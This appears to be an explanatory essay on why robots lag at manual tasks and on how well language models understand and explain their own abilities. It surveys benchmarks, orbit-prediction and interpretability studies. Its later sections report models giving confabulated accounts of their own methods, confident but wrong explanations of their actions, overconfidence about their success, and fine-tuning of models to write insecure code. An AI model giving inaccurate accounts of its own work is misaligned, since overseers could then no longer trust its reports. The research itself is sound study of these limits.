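Robots have become much better at walking. In 2015 an early version of Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid, came second in a robotics contest where many of the robots kept falling over. The current Atlas can breakdance. Yet in March 2026 Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Kuindersma whether their companies' best-known humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst. Kuindersma didn't think the problem was totally solved either. Their robots could probably manage a particular staircase or door, but not every one.

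Robots are further behind in manual jobs, and results vary widely from one job to the next. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the evidence up to February and found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Some could already justify their cost. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, at about 60 per cent of human speed and with a success rate of 99.4 per cent. Physical Intelligence reported 95 per cent success at folding T-shirts and shorts, but 75 per cent for harder items such as jeans. Its robots succeeded about half the time on a set of awkward everyday tasks, including turning a key in a lock.

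Rivière and Denain consider the main obstacle to wider use of robots to be transfer, which means succeeding with new objects and in new places. Most demonstrations showed robots doing jobs they had trained for, in places they had trained in. A robot arm that picks goods in a warehouse can be very reliable because the company controls the warehouse, but a robot in a home has to handle new pans and rearranged furniture.

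*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four publicly available vision-language-action models with human operators at moving wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Each model controlled the same robot arm, which people also operated remotely in 396 runs. The best model took about seven times as long per object as the human operators. This figure includes failures as well as slowness, because an object the robot lost for good counted as taking the full four minutes allowed.

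General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports tests from November in which they controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model practiced a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation test, and most models usually managed to play a given melody on a toy piano. But in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across all ten tasks.

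Those tests measure what a general model can learn in five practice runs. Robots trained specifically to use dishwashers do much better. Rivière and Denain describe one that loads and unloads dishes, adds detergent and starts the wash, though it had not been shown to do this in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Robots that depend on a language model while they work are also slow. In *ACAP* (2026), AI coding agents controlling real robots took an average of 8.9 minutes to put flowers in a vase and 19.2 minutes to prepare a hotel tray, even with an improved method. The frozen program described in *ACE-CaP-0* put flowers in a vase in 1.4 minutes. The two set-ups differ, but a frozen program saves the time that the language model would spend working out each step. The frozen program for plugging in a charger still took about 100 seconds, while most people can do it in a few.

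### Is it the hardware?

Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's robot hardware is "incredibly capable" when a human brain controls it, and that anyone who blames the hardware is making excuses. If bad motors and crude hands held robots back, a skilled person operating one remotely should be nearly as clumsy as the software.

Arkhangelskiy's bin-picking comparison supports his view for one kind of work. The person and the software used the same arm and gripper, so the hardware cannot explain the sevenfold difference between them. Hardware can still explain part of the difference between a remotely operated arm and a bare hand. Holson points out that operators usually cannot feel forces at the robot's wrist, can do little more with the fingers than open and close them, and work to a precision of one to three centimetres. That is good enough for handling towels,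 but a remotely operated robot might do much worse at threading a needle, and the bin-picking test did not cover tasks like that.

Better hardware clearly mattered for walking, as Kim's motors show. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT also thinks robots' bodies are too stiff and heavy to do delicate work easily. A heavy arm is hard to stop, so a small error in position becomes a hard knock. However, he treats this as a reason to control force better, which depends on software as well as hardware.

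### Missing touch, missing data or the wrong kind of control

Brooks thinks that learning from video cannot produce human dexterity because it leaves out touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. He describes a film from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles the match repeatedly and takes about four times as long, although she can still feel the forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

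He also argues that earlier successes of machine learning depended on choosing the right input. Speech recognition, for example, builds on decades of telephone engineering that established which parts of a sound listeners need. Nobody has a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch. Kuindersma similarly says that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot would need to control force intelligently.

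If they are right, watching more videos of hands will not be enough, and robots should do best at tasks where force matters least. The results on towels fit this, as does the slowness of robots that handle objects well, because moving slowly avoids the problem. Agrawal compares it to pushing a chair with a car. A driver who creeps forward can control where the chair goes by controlling the car's position, without thinking about force.

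This explanation doesn't easily account for the remote operators, who feel almost nothing of what the robot touches and still do far better than the software. They probably do better because they have had a lifetime of touch. Brooks cites Johansson's finding that people judge what an object is made of and predict the force it will need, so an operator who sees a steel spoon already has a good idea of how to grip it. Touch may therefore matter more for learning a skill than for using it. A reader objected that a woman born without a sense of touch manages everyday tasks and holds down a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that she could not, for example, find the right object in a bag by feel.

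A version of Polanyi's paradox remains when robots learn from human demonstrations. When a person demonstrates how to grip a cup, she passes on only what the equipment records. A camera does not capture what her fingers feel, and she could not put it into words. Agrawal's group has built a device that may help. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to her own, about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand copies her finger movements, and its touch sensors record the contact.

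Tedrake expects more from data and scale. He has argued for collecting robot data on a large scale and training large models on it, as companies did with text. If he is right, robots should keep improving with more demonstrations, particularly in unfamiliar places, even without new sensors. Some evidence supports this. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence trained a model on data from about 104 homes, and that it did nearly as well in new homes as a model trained in those new homes. The Toyota Research Institute found that a model pretrained on many tasks matched or beat specialist models on nearly all the tasks it tested. But Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that even an internet-sized collection of positions would very likely not be enough by itself.

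Parada's concern is that vision-language-action models basically learn to move between poses. In many learned controllers, the network outputs target positions, and a control law like the one for the whiteboard turns them into forces. If the stiffness is fixed at 10,000 N/m, a hand that misjudges the side of a glass by a millimetre pushes on it with an extra 10 newtons, and an error of a centimetre adds 100. A person would loosen her grip. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the whole design is wrong and that networks should learn about force and acceleration from the start. Agrawal is training simulated humanoids to yield under pressure instead of moving rigidly from one position to another.

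Brooks suspects a different fault in the design. A policy maps current sensor readings directly to current actions, but a person seems to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. On either view, training the same kind of network on more examples should help less and less with delicate contact, while a different kind of controller should do better on the same robot with the same recordings.

We can't use the human operator's advantage to choose between these three explanations, because she has had more data than any robot, including much more touch data, and she controls force as well as position. A direct test would train two policies on the same demonstrations, one with recorded forces and one without, and then vary the number of demonstrations and the kind of controller. The charger experiment suggests that robots could still improve a lot without new hardware, because success with the same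 arms and cameras ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on how the AI model developed the program.

Evolution explains the broad contrast between chess and chores, but it is a poor predictor of which physical skills robots learn first. Animals moved about on land long before any of them handled tools, so on Moravec's account getting around should be the harder skill for machines, yet robots learned it first. Rivière and Denain have a more practical explanation. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course as it crosses a room without consequence, but it has to reach for a glass much more accurately and then control the force of its grip.

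### Building a skill without understanding it

Hurst recalled that Gill Pratt, who had directed MIT's Leg Laboratory, once told him of a big worry that engineers might use reinforcement learning and AI to make robots walk and run before anybody understood how walking works. "And in a lot of ways, we're kind of doing that," Hurst told Quanta Magazine. According to the magazine's editors, Pratt agrees that machine learning could take robots beyond what people formally understand, but disputes that he saw this as a reason to worry.

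The engineers know the basic science, since somebody had to put the laws of motion into the simulation, but they may not know how the policy works. They can look up every number in the network and still be unable to say which sensor readings the robot relies on to catch itself when it stumbles. To find out, they have to experiment on it, much as psychologists do with people. *The VLA Reality Check*, a talk about the PhAIL benchmark, reports that blocking the external camera while the models were working lowered one model's performance by 22 percentage points and another's by only 6. The first model evidently depended on that camera far more, though nobody had programmed it to.

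Tedrake does not find it unusual for engineering to come before theory. In the early days of electricity, he said, Volta was sticking electrodes into frogs. Faraday later did the right experiments, and Maxwell eventually wrote down the equations. He thinks robotics is in its Volta stage. Similarly, people rode bicycles for decades before Carvallo and Whipple worked out that a bicycle could balance itself.

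When engineers don't understand how a robot does a task, it is harder for them to predict what it will do when conditions change. An engineer who has written the rule for the whiteboard can calculate in advance that a board one centimetre closer will raise the force from 2 newtons to 3. The programs in *ACE-CaP-0* allow some of this prediction too, because anyone who reads code can inspect their steps, even though an AI model wrote them. With a neural network that has learned to draw from demonstrations, the engineer would have to move the board and measure the force.

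## What AI models know about their own abilities

Unlike a drawing robot, a chatbot can give an explanation of how it reached an answer. The explanation comes from a language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. It may be as wrong as the catchers' descriptions of their gaze, but researchers can check it more directly than they can check a person's, because anyone who has the network can read and change every number in it.

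### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict where it would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Newton's law also lets us calculate things that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet.

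Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's laws by itself. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation.

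Good predictions alone can't show which of the two astronomers the transformer resembles, so Vafa and colleagues looked at how it learned something new. Suppose a teacher gives two students the value of an unfamiliar quantity at a few points on some orbits and asks them to fill in the rest. A student who thinks in terms of mass, distance and speed will give similar values for two planets in similar situations, even if their paths so far look different, but one who has only memorised the shapes of curves may not. The tendency to fill gaps in one way rather than another is called an inductive bias.

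The researchers made 100 small data sets of 100 examples each. In each set, the new quantity was a simple function of the planet's state, meaning its mass, its position and velocity relative to the sun, and the sun's mass. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each set, giving it a little extra training, and compared the copies' estimates for other orbits. The estimates were often similar for planets in very different states, and different for planets in very similar states.

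They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force. After learning the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the force at the other points badly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated solar systems, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity implied by the transformer's estimates. Five samples produced five different formulas. Three of them, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), did not contain the distance.

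When the sun is much heavier than a planet, the planet's mass cancels out of its motion, so the path alone does not determine the force. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true forces on each test orbit, leaving only the distance to change along the orbit. A very simple method that estimated each force from the two most similar states it had seen recovered Newton's law in all five samples. But that method was given the true masses and distances, while the transformer had to extract whatever it needed from a list of positions.

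Researchers found a similar result with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games chose a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned the networks to reconstruct the board position, the reconstruction was often wrong. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one, so the networks had encoded enough about the board to move legally.

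Chatbots have an advantage over the orbit transformer, because their training text states Newton's law many times. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions along each of five orbits and the force at ten of those positions, then asked for the remaining values without saying that they were forces. Most of the estimates were poor. The test is weak evidence about today's chatbots, because it used only five orbits and models that their makers have since replaced. But it shows that a model can fail to use a law stated in its training text when the problem does not name the quantity involved.

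### Looking for the force inside the network

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed this result to the way Vafa's transformer received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between the earth and the sun, so each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide. The network starts training with no information about which bins are close together. It has to learn from examples that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001 and far from bin 6,000, and after 20 billion tokens it had learned such distances only roughly. When Liu and colleagues read the positions back out of the tokens, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. The network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance if it represents distance this imprecisely.

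Liu and colleagues therefore supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. With this change, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the predictions much steadier. The transformer now predicted better than one given binned coordinates, but it still had no precise representation of the force. The researchers then changed how many past positions it could use.

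Newton's laws need only the last two. If M is the mass of the sun and Δt is a short time between positions, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − (GM/r³) × current position × Δt²

The first two terms keep the planet moving in a straight line at the same speed, and the last one is the sun's pull. Suppose GM is 1 and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0) in a time of 0.2. The formula puts it at (0.9799, 0.1987) after another 0.2, and its true position then is (0.9801, 0.1987).

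Researchers fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, to test whether a quantity can be read from those numbers. When the transformer was given only two positions, a linear probe recovered Newton's force with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. When the transformer was given 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the R² for the dimensions of the ellipse was 0.998. With the longer history, the transformer apparently fitted a curve through the past positions and continued it, as Kepler would have done. It also predicted more accurately this way, even though the force was harder to read from it, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

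Liu and colleagues made the problem easier by giving the sun the same mass in every simulation. In Vafa's simulations, the sun's mass ranged from half to five times that of our own. The formula above requires that mass, so two positions would not have been enough. Three would be, because the third shows how sharply the path is bending.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, objected to fine-tuning as a test because it changes the network and may destroy what the researcher is looking for. They instead froze the networks, trained only a linear probe, and tested it on simulations outside the range of the original training. The probe's estimates of energy in simulated gases and of gravity in orbits could reach correlations above 0.90 with the true values, while methods that altered the network could reduce the correlation to about 0.05. When they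 repeated Vafa's orbit experiment, fine-tuning discarded the quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This would explain why three of Vafa's five formulas contain a mass and no distance. Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it has. In a simulated supernova, it produced accurate estimates of energy from networks that had not learned to predict the explosion.

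Both sides could be right, because they measure different things. Probing a frozen network shows what information it contains, while fine-tuning shows whether the network uses that information when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a network may use only some of the quantities that can be read from it. If a little new training is enough to erase the force, then the transformer did represent the force, but did not apply it to new problems as a physicist applies Newton's law.

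Systems that act can succeed without accurate physics too. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined three kinds of agent that learn an internal simulation of their surroundings, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. They ran each simulation through a recorded series of actions and compared its predictions with what the agent registered when those actions really happened. Agents could score highly even when their simulations went wrong within a few steps. The simulations were less accurate when an agent saw only images and had to infer speed from them. The researchers then removed the parts of one agent, TD-MPC2, that had learned directly from reward, and made it plan with the simulation alone. With images as input, its scores on the pendulum and pole tasks fell sharply, so the removed parts had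 been compensating for the inaccurate simulation. For a version trained on 30 tasks, the accuracy of the simulation was unrelated to the score.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Unlike the orbit transformer, a chatbot can try to describe its method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, adds two numbers and compares this with the explanation the model gives when asked.

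They replaced parts of the network with a substitute whose components, called features, are easier to interpret. One feature might be active for numbers near 36, and another for sums that end in 5. They traced which features activated which others on the way to an answer. Then they suppressed some of these features in the original network to check that the output changed as the tracing predicted.

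To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at the same time. One added roughly 36 and roughly 60, which gave something near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

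That is how schools teach addition, and the training text contains many explanations of it. The text doesn't describe the two routes, because nobody had seen them before. The model learned to add from one set of examples and to explain addition from another, and nothing in its training required its explanation to match its method.

The evidence is limited, because Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network is an approximation. The result also concerns an answer that the model gave immediately, and a model that writes out the carrying first may well use what it has written. The model's description was partly right, because the second route does add the 6 and the 9, apparently using something like a memorised table, as a schoolchild remembers that 6 and 9 make 15.

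### People's explanations of their choices

People also give standard explanations that are false. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers suggested that position might have played a part, nearly all of them denied it.

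Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases explain their choices with common ideas about why somebody would make them, which an onlooker could apply equally well, rather than by observing the causes. Claude's account of carrying the 1 fits this description closely, since anyone who knew how schools teach addition could have written it without looking inside the network. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) similarly compares the explanations language models write to confabulation, in which people with certain brain injuries sincerely give false reasons for what they did.

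Claude's account of its addition is false even as a list of steps, because it includes a carry that the traced computation did not contain. It seems unfair to expect a model to describe its features, since people explain themselves in terms of steps and reasons and nobody expects them to describe their neurons. Adults who add 36 and 59 in their heads often do 36 plus 60 and take away 1, and they can say so. They go through these steps one after another and can remember them. The model's two routes ran side by side within a single pass through the network and left no such steps to remember.

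### When the action works and the explanation does not

Chacón Sartori measured how often a language model's explanations of its own actions are correct. In one task, the model tried to make programs run faster by choosing instructions for the compiler, the software that translates a program into a form the processor can run. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a neural network. Each time, it had to say why its change should help. An action counted as successful if the result improved, and an explanation counted as correct if the quantity it named changed as the model had predicted.

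| Task | Actions that worked | Explanations that held up |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting a network's training | 60% | 90% |

While trying to speed up one program, the model proposed reducing cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. Over ten rounds the program became slightly faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so the improvement came from something else. In the training task, the model correctly diagnosed that a change of training method had made the process unstable, but its fix raised the error from 0.77 to 1.17.

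Chacón Sartori attributes the difference to how much the model could observe. A processor's inner workings are mostly hidden, but programmers have decades of folklore about what speeds programs up, so the model's advice can work even when its explanation is wrong. The training task displays the error and other relevant numbers, which makes a problem easy to diagnose but does not make it easy to fix.

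This account is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 percentage points. The best speed-up in the cache example, which he plots for Claude Opus 4.5, was only 1.3 per cent, so there was not much to explain. All the explanations, right or wrong, were fluent and internally consistent, so a reader could not have told from the quality of the writing which to trust.

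### Predicting success and failure

Being wrong about how one does something is different from being wrong about whether one can do it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring, or "knowing what you know", separately from introspection. Researchers test monitoring by asking a model how likely it is to succeed at a task and then letting it try.

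A model is calibrated about its own abilities if, for example, it succeeds on about 70 of every 100 tasks it gives a 70 per cent chance of success. It can discriminate if it gives higher chances to the tasks it will complete than to those it will fail. A model that gives every task a 70 per cent chance and succeeds on 70 per cent of them is calibrated but cannot discriminate.

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the larger language models they tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would know the answer. This worked well on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds, the estimates were still informative but less well calibrated.

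In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, from the end of 2025, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several of the leading models became more overconfident as they went on. After failing, some models became more cautious, while others did not change.

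They also found that the models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their own estimates, and that the harm came from errors in those estimates. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point and declining scores nothing. A model that estimates its chance of success at 70 per cent should try, because it expects to gain 0.4 points on average. If its real chance is 40 per cent, it will lose an average of 0.2 points per attempt. A fielder who overestimates her speed will likewise run for balls she should leave to someone else.

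Chacón Sartori contrasts a language model with a doctor who can diagnose a disease but knows he cannot treat it, and so refers the patient to someone else. The model in Chacón Sartori's training experiment proposed remedies with the same confidence whether or not they were likely to work, judging by the wording of its explanations, since he did not ask it for probabilities. When Barkan and colleagues asked models for the probability that they would succeed, most had some idea of which tasks they would fail, but on average they overestimated their chances.

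These studies cover models up to 2025. Newer models succeed at much more, but that does not show whether they can judge their limits accurately, because a model can improve at a task faster than its estimates of its own ability improve.

### Describing a tendency

Models can sometimes describe tendencies they have acquired in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on examples of a behaviour without describing it. One model was trained to always choose a gamble over a safe option, using examples that never mentioned risk. When asked to describe itself, it called itself bold or risk-seeking. Models fine-tuned to write code with security flaws similarly reported that their code was insecure.

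The model could describe its tendency to gamble, while the catchers in the earlier experiments could not describe a gaze they had used for years. But a description of a tendency is much less detailed than a description of a method. The model may also have reached its description without observing itself. Its training text links bold choices with people who call themselves bold, so training that makes the choices more likely could make the description more likely too.

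To show that a model has some special access to itself, researchers need to rule out such shortcuts. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues did so by comparing a model's predictions of its own answers with those of a second model trained on a record of the first one's answers. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it used something the record did not contain. It had this advantage on simple tasks but not on more complicated ones, such as predicting properties of a long answer.

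Lindsey ran a more direct test on several versions of Claude in 2025. He recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation. Then he asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

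Because false alarms are so rare, a report of an injected thought is some evidence that there was one, but the absence of a report is very little evidence that there was none. If a model went through 200 trials, half of them with an injection, and caught 20 per cent of the injections with no false alarms, it would say yes 20 times and be right every time. It would say no 180 times and be wrong in 80 of them, or 44 per cent. The experiment also tested only an artificial disturbance that Lindsey introduced, so it does not show that Claude can observe its ordinary workings. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it does addition suggests that this earlier, smaller model, at least, could not.

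### Explaining a procedure without being able to carry it out

Conversely, a model can explain something it cannot do. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o which is larger, 9.9 or 9.11. Both chose 9.11. Claude gave as its reason that "90 is greater than 11 in the hundredths place", which supports 9.9. It also calculated that 9.11 − 9.9 = 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. A person would get 0.21 by borrowing 1 from the units column and forgetting to subtract it there. GPT-4o referred to software version numbers, in which 9.11 does come after 9.9.

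When Zhang asked how to compare decimals, both models correctly said to line up the decimal points and compare digit by digit from the left. Claude used 9.9 and 9.11 as its example and compared them correctly. Zhang points out that this is the reverse of Dennett's "competence without comprehension". In Chacón Sartori's terms, the models had the explanation but did not base their action on it.

Zhang blames the design of the networks. He argues that a model's representation of a symbol such as 9.11 blends all the symbol's meanings in the training text, including dates and version numbers. The layers that produce new values can only approximate exact operations by matching patterns. A model also learns both to explain a procedure and to give its result by predicting the next token, so nothing makes it follow the explanation when it produces the result. He concludes that the problem will persist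 in larger models unless the design changes.

His examples are good evidence that the models of early 2025 could explain a comparison and still get it wrong when they answered immediately. His general conclusion is much less well supported, because Zhang deliberately left out models that use tools or reason in writing before they answer, which is how the strongest models now do difficult calculations. He describes these techniques as workarounds rather than solutions, but he also cites a proof that they extend what a network can compute. A transformer of fixed depth that writes down T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T logical operations can. To work out 23 × 17, for example, a model can write 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161, then add them to get 391.

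People also do long multiplication on paper, and nobody takes this as evidence that they don't understand it. When a model works in written steps, it can write out the rule and then follow it line by line, so its explanation can do what Zhang says it cannot. Models built on the same basic design have since become excellent at mathematics, so his prediction that the gap would remain has not held up for tasks such as comparing decimals.

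Whether a failure counts against a model also depends on what is being tested. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as a language model plus a harness, the program around it that calls tools and keeps track of the task. An agent whose harness passes every subtraction to a calculator is competent at subtraction even if its language model is not. But if the model has to decide when to use the calculator, it needs some idea of which calculations it would get wrong. Zhang makes the same point about all the remedies he considers, and a model's ignorance of its limits does the most harm when it has to make this kind of decision.

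### What would count as understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that the internal workings of a network can give good reasons to say that a model understands something. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and look for three kinds of connection.

The simplest kind of understanding is having a concept, which connects different descriptions of one thing. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. It was active when the bridge came up in different languages and in pictures, and it reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is the most important evidence because it shows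 that the model uses the feature to produce its answers, rather than the feature merely accompanying the topic.

The second kind connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and tracks changes in them. The third is a principle that unifies many facts. The best examples come from small networks that first memorise the answers to a set of problems and, after much more training, abruptly begin to solve new ones. At about the same time, the network usually becomes simpler by some measures, as though it had replaced the memorised answers with a rule.

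Beckmann and Queloz think that memorised fragments, rough rules of thumb and real principles exist side by side in the same model, and that the useful question is which of them produces a given answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by combining an estimate with a table of last digits. This method is arguably a small piece of understanding in their sense, since it gives the right answer to sums the model has never seen, but Haiku did not mention it when explaining how it added.

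Their view is compatible with Chacón Sartori's warning about fluent explanations, because his warning is about what a model writes about its work and their view is about how it does the work. A model can use a sound method and describe it wrongly, or describe a sound method it didn't use.

By their standard, the orbit experiments have yet to show that the transformer uses the force to make its predictions. Liu and colleagues read the force from the network with linear probes, which is like finding that a feature is active whenever the bridge comes up. The corresponding test would be to increase the force represented inside the network and see whether the predicted planet turns more sharply, as it would around a heavier sun.
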